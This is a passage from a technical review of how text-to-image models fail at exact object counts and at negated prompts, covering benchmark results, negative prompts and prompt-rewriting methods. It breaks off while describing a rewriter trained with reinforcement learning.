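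The link between starting noise and object count is also weaker in models that nobody has retrained. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five open models as released, keeping the object and the starting noise fixed and changing only the number in the prompt. People who did not know the requested numbers counted the objects in 3,088 of the images. Above about ten objects, changing the number left the composition of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images mostly unchanged. The count changed about as much as it would have with a new seed, and it was as likely to move away from the requested number as towards it.

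Yue and Vance then replaced only the fine detail of the noise, meaning features smaller than about an eighth of the image. The composition stayed the same, but the count changed about two-thirds as much as it did when the number changed. In this model, then, the coarse noise determines where a crowd goes, while the number of objects depends on finer detail.

### Fifteen models, one to fifteen objects

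The test with the widest range of models is T2ICountBench, which Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*. It covers fifteen models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, and gives each one 525 prompts such as "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style". The prompts ask for 1 to 15 objects, with the number always in digits, and vary the scene, the style and the type of object (fruit, people, animals, shapes, furniture or plants). Each model drew four images per prompt, and five graduate students judged them. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the four images had exactly the right number. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement).

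The second column of the table averages over all scenes and styles. The third covers only plain pictures set in a home, and the last four cover the same pictures with the request reworded. All figures are percentages of prompts.

| Model | All settings | Plain, home | Multiplication | Addition | Grid | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen-3 | 43 | 58 | 33 | 29 | 49 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39 | 46 | 39 | 30 | 36 | 33 |
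| Doubao | 37 | 48 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| Hunyuan | 37 | 45 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 26 |
| Star-3 Alpha | 37 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 29 | 22 |
| WanX2.1 | 37 | 50 | 35 | 19 | 34 | 30 |
| FLUX 1.1 | 35 | 38 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 13 |
| Kling | 35 | 40 | 17 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Firefly 3 | 34 | 42 | 10 | 16 | 39 | 17 |
| GLM-4 | 32 | 46 | 36 | 35 | 39 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 32 | 41 | 27 | 27 | 35 | 19 |
| DALL·E 3 | 30 | 36 | 38 | 20 | 33 | 16 |
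| Grok 3 | 29 | 34 | 26 | 35 | 26 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 26 | 29 | 18 | 15 | 30 | 13 |
| Recraft V3 | 25 | 37 | 29 | 26 | 26 | 15 |
| Average | 34 | 42 | 26 | 23 | 34 | 20 |

No model's success rate averaged above 43% over all settings. The number of objects requested mattered most. The models succeeded on roughly 60% to 80% of prompts for one to five objects, and on 10% to 30% for six to ten. For eleven to fifteen, only Imagen-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Hunyuan got above 10%, while Recraft V3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded on 2%.

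The setting also affected accuracy, which averaged 42% for a home and 21% for a city. Imagen-3 fell from 58% to 16%. When Guo and colleagues asked for eight trees, models often added more in the background, presumably because streets in photographs tend to have rows of trees. Style made less difference, with accuracy of 42% for plain pictures, 38% for cartoons and 34% for watercolours.

Accepting one success in four raises all these figures. For the 42% average on plain home pictures, the share of single images that were right would also be 42% if each prompt either always succeeded or always failed. If every image had the same independent chance p of being right, then

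1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.42, so p = 1 − 0.58^(1/4) ≈ 0.13

The true share of individual images that are correct should be between 13% and 42%. It could be as low as 10.5% only if no prompt had more than one correct image among its four, which is unlikely because some prompts ask for a single object.

### Putting the number another way

Guo and colleagues tried four ways of breaking a number into easier parts, roughly as a person might when drawing many things on one sheet:

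| Wording | Example | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Generate 12 watermelons …" | 42 |
| Multiplication | "Generate 3 times 4 watermelons …" | 26 |
| Addition | "Generate 5 plus 6 triangles …" | 23 |
| Grid | "Generate 12 watermelons …, with a 3 row 4 column grid" | 34 |
| Positions | "Generate 5 triangles on the left, 6 triangles on the right …" | 20 |

Of the sixty combinations of model and new wording, three beat the original prompt. DALL·E 3 went from 36% to 38% with multiplication, Grok 3 from 34% to 35% with addition, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 29% to 30% with the grid. Each score is based on about ninety prompts, so each gain is only one or two prompts and could easily be chance. Some losses were very large, such as Doubao's fall from 48% to 8% with positions.

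Hardly anyone would ask for "3 times 4 watermelons", and a person might take it to mean twelve watermelons or three pictures of four. For a prime number, the multiplication wording becomes something like "1 times 7 apples". The multiplication and addition wordings also leave out the total, so "12" appears nowhere in the prompt and the generator has to do the arithmetic. The errors suggest that the models did not interpret these prompts as intended. With "2 times 7 apples", nearly all of them got both numbers wrong, and with six plus six they tended to draw six. The multiplication and addition scores are good evidence that image generators can't do arithmetic, but they don't show much about how well a clearer request would work.

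The position wording is ordinary English, but it also leaves out the total, and it contains two numbers. GeckoNum shows that having two numbers is enough to make models less accurate. For requests of up to four objects, DALL·E 3 drew the right number 76% of the time when the prompt named one kind of object and 48% when it named two, as in "3 durians and three bonsais". Stable Diffusion 3 fell from 82% to 42%. Raters checked each number separately, so the drop does not come from having to get both right at once.

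The objection mostly doesn't apply to the grid wording, which keeps the total and makes the request more explicit by adding the layout. Raters checked only the total, so models weren't penalized for drawing twelve watermelons in the wrong number of rows. Fourteen of the fifteen models still did worse than with the plain request, although some of the loss may come from prime numbers, which give an unusual grid of a single row.

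Yue and Vance tested more natural wording on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They asked for 12, 20 and 30 objects in words, in digits, and in phrases like "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four". An automatic counter found the exact number in at most 6.9% of images for any of the three wordings. Odd English therefore doesn't explain the errors for this model and these numbers.

The generator does receive information about the requested number. Yue and Vance's simple linear model could put pairs of large numbers in the right order 89% of the time using one of the text encoder's vectors. Yet asking for a larger number did not reliably produce a larger crowd. The researchers amplified the effect of the number word, gave different numbers to the two text encoders, and trained the generator further on images with known counts, but none of these changes gave large numbers a clear effect.

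Showing the model a layout worked much better. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the model's own pictures, arranged copies of it in a grid of the requested size, and mixed in about ten parts of noise to one part of picture. The model then generated images starting from this mixture, using the same prompt. People found the requested number of objects in 59% of the images, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt.

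Yue and Vance also tested prompts that asked for a different number of objects than the grid contained. Across three models, the images had the grid's number 50% to 64% of the time and the prompt's number at most 3.5% of the time. The prompt did affect the kind of object: when it named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium turned most of the grid into that object in 75% of images. The method lowers image quality, and someone has to build the grid first, so Yue and Vance present it as a test of where a number can enter the model rather than as a tool.

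### Where models now go wrong

The better generators in 2026 usually draw the right number of objects when asked for up to four. They start to miscount somewhere between five and ten, and they seldom get the number exactly right above ten.

On GenEval's counting prompts, which ask for at most four objects, *Mamoda2.5* (2026) lists scores of 0.89 for Qwen-Image and 0.79 for FLUX.1-dev. Accuracy declines above four objects, most clearly in a 2025 test by Zhao and colleagues that used human counts. They ran the simplest GeckoNum prompts on GPT-4o, then the image model in ChatGPT. It drew the right number every time for one, two and three objects, 92.5% of the time for four, 71% for five, 55% to 65% for six to nine, and 12.5% for ten.

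*Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026) tested models on pictures for teaching arithmetic, which often contain several groups of things. Several of the stronger models scored around 50% for one to five objects and 20% to 25% for six to ten. When people sorted the mistakes in a sample of those pictures, 90.4% involved a wrong quantity.

Above ten, models differ in a way that exact scores hide. One model may draw 18 objects for a request of 20 and 23 for a request of 25, and another may draw about eight for both. Neither is ever exact, but only one responds to the number. Yue and Vance therefore took pairs of images made from the same noise and checked how often the larger request produced more objects, leaving out ties. A model that disregards the number would score about 50%. These are the results by people's counts:

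| Model | Larger request gives more objects, 2–8 (%) | Larger request gives more objects, 12–25 (%) | Exact number, 12–30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 57 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 89 | 65 | 3 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89 | 73 | 13 |
| Qwen-Image | 99 | 78 | 21 |

In FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, the two newest of the five models, the number of objects drawn still depends loosely on the number requested up to about 25. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it stops doing so soon after ten. People counted only sixteen kinds of object for each model, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is well supported.

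Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems on even larger numbers, with requests from 1 to 100. Their score falls as the relative error grows, so drawing 16 objects when asked for 20 scores roughly 0.8. FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.56 for requests of up to 25 and 0.08 for requests of 76 to 100. None of the five commercial systems scored above 0.16 in that range, although the OpenAI images in the study came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025 and are well out of date.

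Scores of this kind need careful reading because a generator can do fairly well by always drawing the same safe number. Yue and Vance calculated that one that always drew sixteen objects would be off by only 27% on average for requests between 12 and 30. Software that counts objects can also be wrong. One widely used detector counted fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s pictures when the prompt specified 25 than when it specified 12, although people saw more.

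Vision-language judges do better, but their errors add up when they must answer several questions about each picture. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), a judge correctly answered 97% of questions about whether a picture contained a given number of objects, but it accepted the true number and no other for only 90% of pictures. People also struggle when there are many objects. In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, their agreement fell from 0.82 (Fleiss' kappa) for requests of up to 25 objects to 0.33 for requests of 76 to 100.

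Closed models from late 2026 have improved, but they still fail most hard counting prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses prompts written to be as difficult as possible, and one of its nine groups covers quantity and precision. This group includes requests for large numbers of objects, such as 35, but also for exact ratios, angles and instrument readings, so it is not a pure test of counting. An image passes only if it meets every condition. Nano Banana Pro, Google's best image model in the test, passed 17.1% of these prompts, and GPT-Image-2.5 passed 13.2%. The older Nano Banana passed 1.3%, and GPT-Image-1 passed 2.7%.

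Hu and colleagues also gave the prompts to GPT-6 Astra, a language model, and had it write a program to draw each picture. This method passed 40.8% of the quantity and precision prompts, more than twice as many as the best image generator. A program can place 35 objects with a loop that runs 35 times. The pictures were less attractive, however.

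## Negation: leaving out what the prompt rules out

A prompt can also include a negation, a statement that something must be absent or must not hold. Most of the models that Kajić and colleagues tested on counting handled "no" worse than "many".

A prompt can negate an object ("a desk without a lamp"), a property ("a non-red cup") or a relation ("a backpack that is not above the parking meter"). A bare desk satisfies the first prompt. The second calls for a cup of some other colour, so an image with no cup is wrong. The third requires both the backpack and the parking meter to appear, since otherwise their relative position cannot be judged.

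Negation also takes several forms. A prompt can describe a room as having no lamp on, as unlit, or as dark. Linguists call these forms syntactic (a separate word such as "no" or "not"), morphological (a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less") and lexical (a word with the opposite meaning). A reader pictures much the same room each time, but the generator receives the word "lamp" in the first case, a form of "lit" in the second, and neither in the third.

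### Correct by accident

A model can score high on negated prompts even if the word "not" has no effect on its output. Elfatairy and colleagues give the example of "a cup that is not flying". Cups rarely fly, so a picture generated from this prompt will nearly always be correct.

Telling a generator to leave something out can also make it more likely to appear. Suppose "a scientist" gives a person with glasses in 40% of pictures, "a scientist wearing glasses" in 95%, and "a scientist not wearing glasses" in 60%. Adding "not" lowers the rate from 95% to 60%, but the user would have done better not to mention glasses at all. Guo and Du (2026), in *VSF*, say that generators sometimes behave this way, but they give no figures.

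A complete test therefore needs a positive prompt, a negated prompt, and a control prompt that does not mention the matter. Two large benchmarks from autumn 2026 compare positive prompts with negated ones, but neither includes the control.

### Forbidden colours, materials and positions

In NegT2IBench, Elfatairy and colleagues tried to make it rare for a model to satisfy a negation by accident. A language model chose colours, materials and positions that the objects could plausibly have, so that each negation rules out something that might otherwise appear. Every named object has to be in the picture, so a model cannot pass "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench. The 4,800 prompts combine up to two positive statements with up to two negated ones, and a negated prompt names as many objects as its positive counterpart. Detectors and classifiers check each statement separately. Their verdicts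 agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 72.0, compared with 65.6 for one annotator against the other two.

Eleven models generated four images per prompt, 211,200 in all. (Stable Diffusion 1.5 counts as two of the eleven because it ran with two different text encoders.) Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one.

| Model | One positive statement (%) | One negated statement (%) | Highest possible negated score if "not" had no effect (%) |
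|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 76.3 | 42.6 | 23.7 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 72.8 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 | 42.1 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 44.8 |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 63.9 |
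| Stable Diffusion 1.5, negation-aware encoder | 35.7 | 44.3 | 64.3 |

The last column subtracts each positive score from 100%, which partly makes up for the missing control. If "not" had no effect, "a non-red cup" would produce the same pictures as "a red cup", and every picture that passes the positive prompt would fail the negated one. FLUX.2 [dev] passes 76.3% of positive prompts, so in that case it could pass at most 23.7% of negated ones. It passes 42.6%, so the negation changed its pictures.

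BLIP3-o NEXT, HunyuanImage-2.1, Janus-Pro-7B and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large also exceed their limits by five points or more. The remaining scores are below the limit or within sampling error of it, so they are not evidence that "not" had any effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better on negated prompts than on positive ones, but a generator that seldom draws what its prompts mention can do well on negated prompts even if it ignores the "not".

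The effect on accuracy depends on what the prompt negates. For colour, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. That is above the limit of 15.0%, so "non-red" had some effect, but far too little. For nearness, accuracy barely moved, from 45.8% to 43.2%, and for depth ("in front of", "behind") it rose from 41.7% to 44.0%. Both negated scores are well below their limits of 54.2% and 58.3%, so neither is a success. More than half of the passes on negated depth came from pictures in which the two objects were at about the same depth, so the software found neither in front.

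Of the 280,067 statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden. Another 25.9% failed because a property or relation the prompt asked for was missing, and the rest failed because of missing objects, extra objects or ambiguous positions. For colour, forbidden content accounted for 61% of failures. Meeting several conditions at once is already difficult, and negation makes it harder. When a prompt contained two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of images right.

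The arithmetic above can show that "not" changed the pictures, but not whether naming red made red more likely than saying nothing about colour. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that a control prompt would help and leave it to future work. The benchmark also covers only open models.

### Pairs of pictures

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, directly compare the pictures a model generates from a negated prompt and from its positive version. Each pair of prompts in their benchmark, T2I-NSI, describes scenes such as a jungle clearing where a tiger is absent and one where a tiger is present. Both pictures start from the same seed where the model allows it. A language model wrote 759,869 pairs of prompts about 5,082 kinds of object. Three open models generated pictures for about 152,000 of these pairs each,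 and three closed models did so for between 228 and 1,200 pairs from a separate set.

Three automatic tools (CLIP, a question-answering model and an object detector) each rate from 0 to 1 how confidently they find the tiger in a picture. The middle rating is R, and the score for a pair is

NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ comes from the positive prompt's picture and R⁻ from the negated one's. A score of 1 means that the tiger appears when requested and disappears when negated. A score near 0 usually means that the negation made no difference, though a model that never draws tigers would also score 0. Gautam and colleagues therefore also sort the pairs by whether each rating is high (at least 0.7) or low (at most 0.3).

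The tools look only for the tiger, not for "no tiger", because vision-language models also make mistakes with negated questions. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found a large drop in accuracy when the questions were negated.

The open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 0.090. On the same prompts as GPT-Image-1.5, the open models averaged 0.027, less than a third of its score. Midjourney v7 scored 0.027 on its 228 pairs, no better than the open models. The test did not include newer closed models such as GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro.

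A model could invert a negation, drawing the tiger only when told to leave it out. The tools detected this in 5 of about 456,000 pairs from the open models. That figure is low partly because an inverted pair requires a low rating for the positive picture, which only about 0.6% of pairs had. Human ratings, which are better evidence here, showed 3 inverted pairs in 600.

The main failure was incomplete suppression. For the open models, the tools rated the negated thing high under both prompts in 13% to 17% of picture pairs and gave it a somewhat reduced rating in another 9% to 13%. Less than 0.3% of pairs were clean successes. Human raters still saw the negated thing in 87.3% of the pictures that FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image made from negated prompts.

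Human and automatic labels for individual pairs agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.09. More than 70% of the open models' pairs could not be classified automatically because the tools' ratings were too weak, while people judged that the target was present in both pictures in 59.8% of the pairs they saw. People also found more clean successes than the tools did, 6.2% compared with 0.5%.

The way the three ratings combine explains some of this. CLIP's ratings mostly stay between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture shows, and the detector's hardly change either. Suppose CLIP gives 0.61, the detector 0.75 and the question-answering model 0.95. If the tiger vanishes and only the question-answering model's rating changes, falling to 0.05, the middle rating drops from 0.75 to 0.61. The score is that drop, 0.14, although the negation worked perfectly. The gap between closed and open models is probably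 real, but the scores are a poor guide to how often a user will get a correct picture.

### Why the lamp appears anyway

People who write captions describe what a picture shows and seldom mention what it lacks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, searched LAION-400M, a set of 414 million captioned web images used to train public versions of CLIP. They found a negation word in only 0.70% of the captions. In many of those captions, the negation had nothing to do with the picture. For example, a photograph of ribs was captioned with a promise that the cook "will NOT fail with this technique".

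CLIP's training therefore did little to teach it to distinguish "a lamp" from "no lamp", or two captions with their colours swapped. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested this with NegBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the true description of a picture from four options. On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true description said what was there and 3% of the time when it said what was missing. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP does worse than chance because it tends to choose the sentence that mentions things in the picture, even if the sentence denies them. For a picture of a cat, it often prefers "this image does not include a cat" to "this image does not include a dog".

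Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP's vectors for 24 positive and 24 negated phrasings about the same object and found that the two groups overlapped. An encoder trained only on text kept them apart, so the distinction is not especially hard to represent. Larger versions of CLIP, up to 632 million parameters, did no better on NegBench.

More training data helps if it includes negation. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on ordinary captions, its score on one set of questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. Captions that also mentioned absent objects raised it to 47.3%, and adding exercises in which the model chose among nearly identical captions raised it to 54.4%. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that problems with negation come from the way training compares pictures with texts as well as from scarce data. The gain from the extra exercises fits that view.

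The generator also makes negation difficult because every weight in the attention formula is positive, so a region cannot give the word "lamp" a weight below zero. The word "no" has to work indirectly, by changing the vector for "lamp" or how later layers respond to it, and the generator can learn this only from examples. Naming the lamp thus conditions the image toward a lamp, and the negation has to undo that. Qwen-Image uses a full language model as its text encoder, yet its score on negated prompts in NegT2IBench is barely above the highest score possible if "not" had no effect.

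### Replacing the text encoder

If the encoder were the main obstacle, a better one should fix a good deal. Park and colleagues built one, NegationCLIP, by training CLIP's text encoder further on 229,000 captions, including some derived from questions with the answer "no". For other captions, a language model suggested an object that might plausibly be in a captioned photograph, a vision-language model confirmed that it was missing, and the language model added its absence to the caption. When they used NegationCLIP in Stable Diffusion without changing the generator, the share of correct images on 107 negated prompts rose from 29.5% to 44.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 30.8% to 42.1% for Stable Diffusion XL.

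Elfatairy and colleagues saw almost none of this gain. With NegationCLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall accuracy on NegT2IBench rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, and its accuracy on a single negated statement rose from 44.1% to 44.3%. However, the two runs used different guidance weights, 9.0 and 7.5, which could have hidden a benefit or produced the small gain.

The earlier result has a weakness too, because its judge, an older question-answering model called mPLUG, agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 16.0 in Elfatairy and colleagues' validation. The tests also differed in content. The 107 prompts included missing objects, such as "a street with no lights", while NegT2IBench negates only properties and relations. Swapping the encoder may help with missing objects but do little for negated properties and relations.

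*SpaceVLM* (2025) reports a larger gain from changing the text vector. Its method removes the negated concept from CLIP's vector, which improved the accuracy of the generator GALIP by up to 37% on the same 107 prompts. The edit does not transfer directly to Stable Diffusion, which receives a vector for every token, because GALIP receives a single vector for the whole prompt.

### Negative prompts

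A negative prompt avoids the problem of reading "not". The user types "a desk" in the ordinary box and "lamp" in a separate one. With the negative prompt's conditioning, c⁻, in place of the empty prompt, the guidance formula rearranges to

ε̂ = s · ε(z, c) − (s − 1) · ε(z, c⁻)

At a guidance weight of 7.5, the prediction for "a desk" is multiplied by 7.5, and the prediction for "lamp" is multiplied by 6.5 and subtracted. The subtraction replaces the word "not", so the text encoder only has to encode "lamp", a plain description of the kind it handles well.

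The subtraction, however, acts on the model's predictions rather than on words, as *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) points out. Its effect therefore depends on timing. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. In one example, attention for the word "glasses" in an ordinary prompt settled on the woman's face within the first four steps. When the word was in a negative prompt, this happened only at the eighth step, because the face had to form before the model could locate glasses on it. Once attention settles in the right place, the positive and negative predictions cancel and the object disappears. If this happens too late, the object is already nearly complete and only its details change.

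Applying the negative prompt too early can even create the object it is meant to exclude. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt in only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that had none when generated without the negative prompt. They argue that, against a plain background, subtracting an object's outline leaves a pattern in its shape, just as adding it would, and the later steps develop that pattern into the object. They recommend starting the negative prompt partway through, after the layout has formed. They tested a small set of prompts on one older model, but the mechanism follows fairly directly from the formula.

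Fast models pose a different problem. Developers have trained many of them to draw a picture in one to eight steps with s = 1, and at that value the negative prompt drops out of the formula. Forcing a higher weight on such a model gives garish colours and often leaves the unwanted object in place. Guo and Du move the subtraction into attention instead. Each region attends to the tokens of both prompts at once, and the contributions of the negative prompt's tokens have their sign reversed:

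Z = softmax(Q · [K⁺, K⁻]ᵀ / √d) · [V⁺, −αV⁻]

Here Q comes from the regions, K and V are the keys and contributions of the tokens in the positive (+) and negative (−) prompts, and α sets the strength. A region where a wheel is forming puts a lot of weight on "wheels" in the negative prompt, so it is pushed strongly away from wheels, while a patch of sky is hardly pushed at all. The method is called Value Sign Flip (VSF).

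They tested it on 200 deliberately hard pairs, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt. A vision-language judge decided how often the unwanted thing was absent and how often the main object was there:

| System | Unwanted thing absent | Main object present |
|---|---|---|
| Few-step model, no negative input | 0.195 | 0.990 |
| 28-step model, ordinary negative prompt | 0.300 | 1.000 |
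| VSF, quality setting | 0.420 | 0.980 |
| VSF, strong setting | 0.545 | 0.870 |
| Qwen-Image, negation written in the prompt | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| Qwen-Image, negative prompt | 0.190 | 0.973 |
| Nano Banana | 0.498 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o | 0.705 | 0.978 |

In the two Qwen-Image rows, the negative prompt removed the unwanted thing nearly twice as often as the written negation, but it still failed four times in five. Some of the successes in the table are accidental, since a model with no negative input avoided the unwanted thing in 19.5% of images. Some of the ordinary prompts also contain words such as "empty", which already hint at the absence. People checked the ranking on only ten prompts, though VSF came out well ahead there too.

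### Saying what should be there instead

A user without a negative-prompt box can try an affirmative description, such as "dirty" for "not clean". T2I-NSI allows a rough comparison of the forms. These are the scores of the three open models, where 1 would mean perfect suppression:

| Model | Lexical ("dirty") | Morphological ("unlit") | Syntactic ("no streetlights") |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
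| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

All three models responded most to lexical negation, about two to five times as much as to "no" and "not". However, the forms appear in different prompts, so the requests differ in more than wording, and the tools may detect dirt more easily than a missing streetlight. The lexical group also includes prompts with words like "absent", which still name the unwanted thing. A test using only paraphrases that don't name it might show a larger difference.

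An older experiment suggests how much replacement can help. Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, asked DALL·E 3 for "something that is not a potato", and did the same with five other things. People judged that 12.3% of the images matched the prompt when it went to the generator unchanged, and 40.7% when GPT-4 rewrote it first. By the researchers' count, only about 13% of the rewrites replaced the potato with something else. Another 71% kept the word "potato" and added suggestions such as a bowl of strawberries, which often produced strawberries and a potato.

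Conwell and colleagues expected the replacements to work almost every time but did not score them separately. If the replacements did work that often, about a third of the other rewrites must also have worked to reach 40.7%. So suggesting an alternative seems to help somewhat even when the forbidden word stays in the prompt. The researchers point out that people probably do something similar, since someone asked to imagine a thing that is not a sheep first has to choose another thing.

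Some negations have no good affirmative version. Rewriting "a non-red cup" as "a blue cup" specifies a colour that the user left open. A tiger has no opposite, so an affirmative prompt for a clearing without one can only describe the clearing.

Leaving out the name of an unwanted object works if the rest of the prompt doesn't suggest that object. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a bakery without bread" in *Negation without Confusion*. The word "bakery" suggests bread, whereas a room without bread causes no trouble. Affirmative words can fail for the same reason. On the paper's prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.250 out of 1 for "empty" and 0.762 for "no", although the prompts paired the two words with different scenes.

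One remedy uses a language model to write two sets of descriptions, one of the wanted scene and one of the unwanted thing. For "a shoe without laces", the wanted set includes "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper". The method finds the main direction of each set's text vectors, then moves the prompt's vector towards the wanted direction and removes the unwanted direction from it. This adds the affirmative description to the conditioning without changing the user's wording. FLUX.1's average score rose from 0.661 to 0.842. Its score rose from 0.250 to 0.667 on prompts with "without" but fell from 0.845 to 0.765 on prompts with "missing".

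## What more explicit wording changes

Replacing "not clean" with "dirty" is one way to reword a prompt. More broadly, the usual advice is to describe the picture in more detail and state clearly what matters. Extra words can help in three ways, but most experiments with detailed prompts test more than one of them at once.

More explicit wording can settle something the prompt left open. "Five apples" leaves the arrangement to the generator, while "five apples in a row on a wooden table" specifies it. It can also put the request into the form of the captions the generator learned from, as when "5 apples, table" becomes "a still-life photograph of five apples on a wooden table". Or it can repeat a condition that was already clear, as in "exactly five apples, no more and no fewer than five". Someone who asked for five apples and got six will probably try repetition first, but there is less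 evidence that it works than there is for the other two changes.

### Writing prompts like captions

Caption style became important in 2023 with DALL·E 3. OpenAI trained the model on detailed captions and had a language model expand each user's prompt before generation. Both steps are now common. Prompt expansion complements training on detailed captions because a generator trained on whole paragraphs has seen few texts as short as "a red cube".

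Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *i1* by training models on public image collections and changing one design choice at a time. Models trained on long captions were stronger than those trained on short captions, but they did worse on short prompts. Having a language model rewrite the prompts reduced the problem. A short prompt can be clear and still be unlike anything in the training text, so rewriting helps partly by compensating for how developers trained the generator.

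The report on the open image model *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) includes an example of how much a prompt's form can matter. Two Chinese prompts for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style differed only by the character for "and". Adding it broke up a fixed four-character idiom, and the picture changed markedly although the meaning did not. This is only one pair of pictures, and a different seed can also change a picture.

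The Boogu team concludes that each generator needs its own rewriter, since wording that matches one model's training captions may not match another's. It also argues that captions limit what any rewording can achieve. If the training captions never mention how many objects a picture contains, the generator has little chance to learn exact numbers, and no prompt can teach it later. The team bases both points on practical experience, not on an experiment.

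### Searching for a wording that works

A direct way to find out whether wording matters is to try many versions of a prompt and keep the best. Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptMix++*, automated this. They started from lists of two to eight criteria, such as "four cows", "a glass texture" and "a tiny rose", which GPT-4o had turned into an ordinary prompt. The generator drew a picture, and GPT-4o judged it with one yes-or-no question per criterion. The score was the product of the probabilities of "yes",

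score = P(yes₁) · P(yes₂) · … · P(yesₙ)

GPT-4o then proposed a new prompt based on the record of earlier prompts, scores and comments. The researchers settled on five rounds because more did not reliably help. They tested 300 lists for each number of criteria, with five pictures per prompt. The table shows average percentage scores before and after the search.

| Criteria | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Playground v2.5 |
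|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.4 → 88.2 | 73.6 → 87.7 | 73.2 → 83.1 |
| 4 | 46.0 → 60.5 | 35.1 → 51.2 | 24.1 → 35.1 |
| 6 | 20.7 → 31.3 | 15.7 → 27.7 | 6.2 → 11.6 |
| 8 | 8.5 → 12.7 | 6.7 → 12.3 | 0.3 → 1.9 |

Gan and colleagues note that the gains shrink for the longest lists of criteria and suggest that the models reach their limits there. The gains do shrink in percentage points, but they grow relative to the original score. The search raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score by about a fifth with two criteria and nearly doubled it with eight. Even then, the score with eight criteria was 12%, so about seven pictures in eight were still wrong.

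The gains also depended on the kind of criterion. Shape improved most for DALL·E 3, by 11.5 points on average, and position and size improved by more than 12 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Numbers hardly improved for any of the three models. Gan and colleagues observe that a number leaves little room for rephrasing.

The starting prompts already contained every criterion, so the search did not succeed by adding forgotten requirements. The gain may have come from settling the layout or from changing the style, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Prompts optimised for DALL·E 3 worked almost as well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as prompts optimised for it, which suggests that the search found more than the quirks of one generator, though models trained on similar machine-written captions may share quirks. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, revised them and judged the pictures,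 so some of the gain may come from producing pictures that GPT-4o scores highly.

### Rewriters that learn from pictures

Searching for a better wording for every prompt is slow. A rewriter can instead learn in advance which wordings work. The generator's weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the text.

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters in this way. For each prompt it writes seven rewrites. The generator draws the original and all seven from the same starting noise, and software scores the pictures. If the original's score r₀ is below a threshold, rewrite i earns the credit

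A_i = r_i − r₀

Above the threshold, the credit measures how far the rewrite's score is above or below the average of the seven. Either way, the credit has an upper and a lower limit. Training makes rewrites with positive credit more likely. SCOPE refines ordinary reinforcement learning by having the rewriter mark where each phrase ends and giving all the words in a phrase the same weight, so that training reinforces or discourages "four handbags" as a unit.

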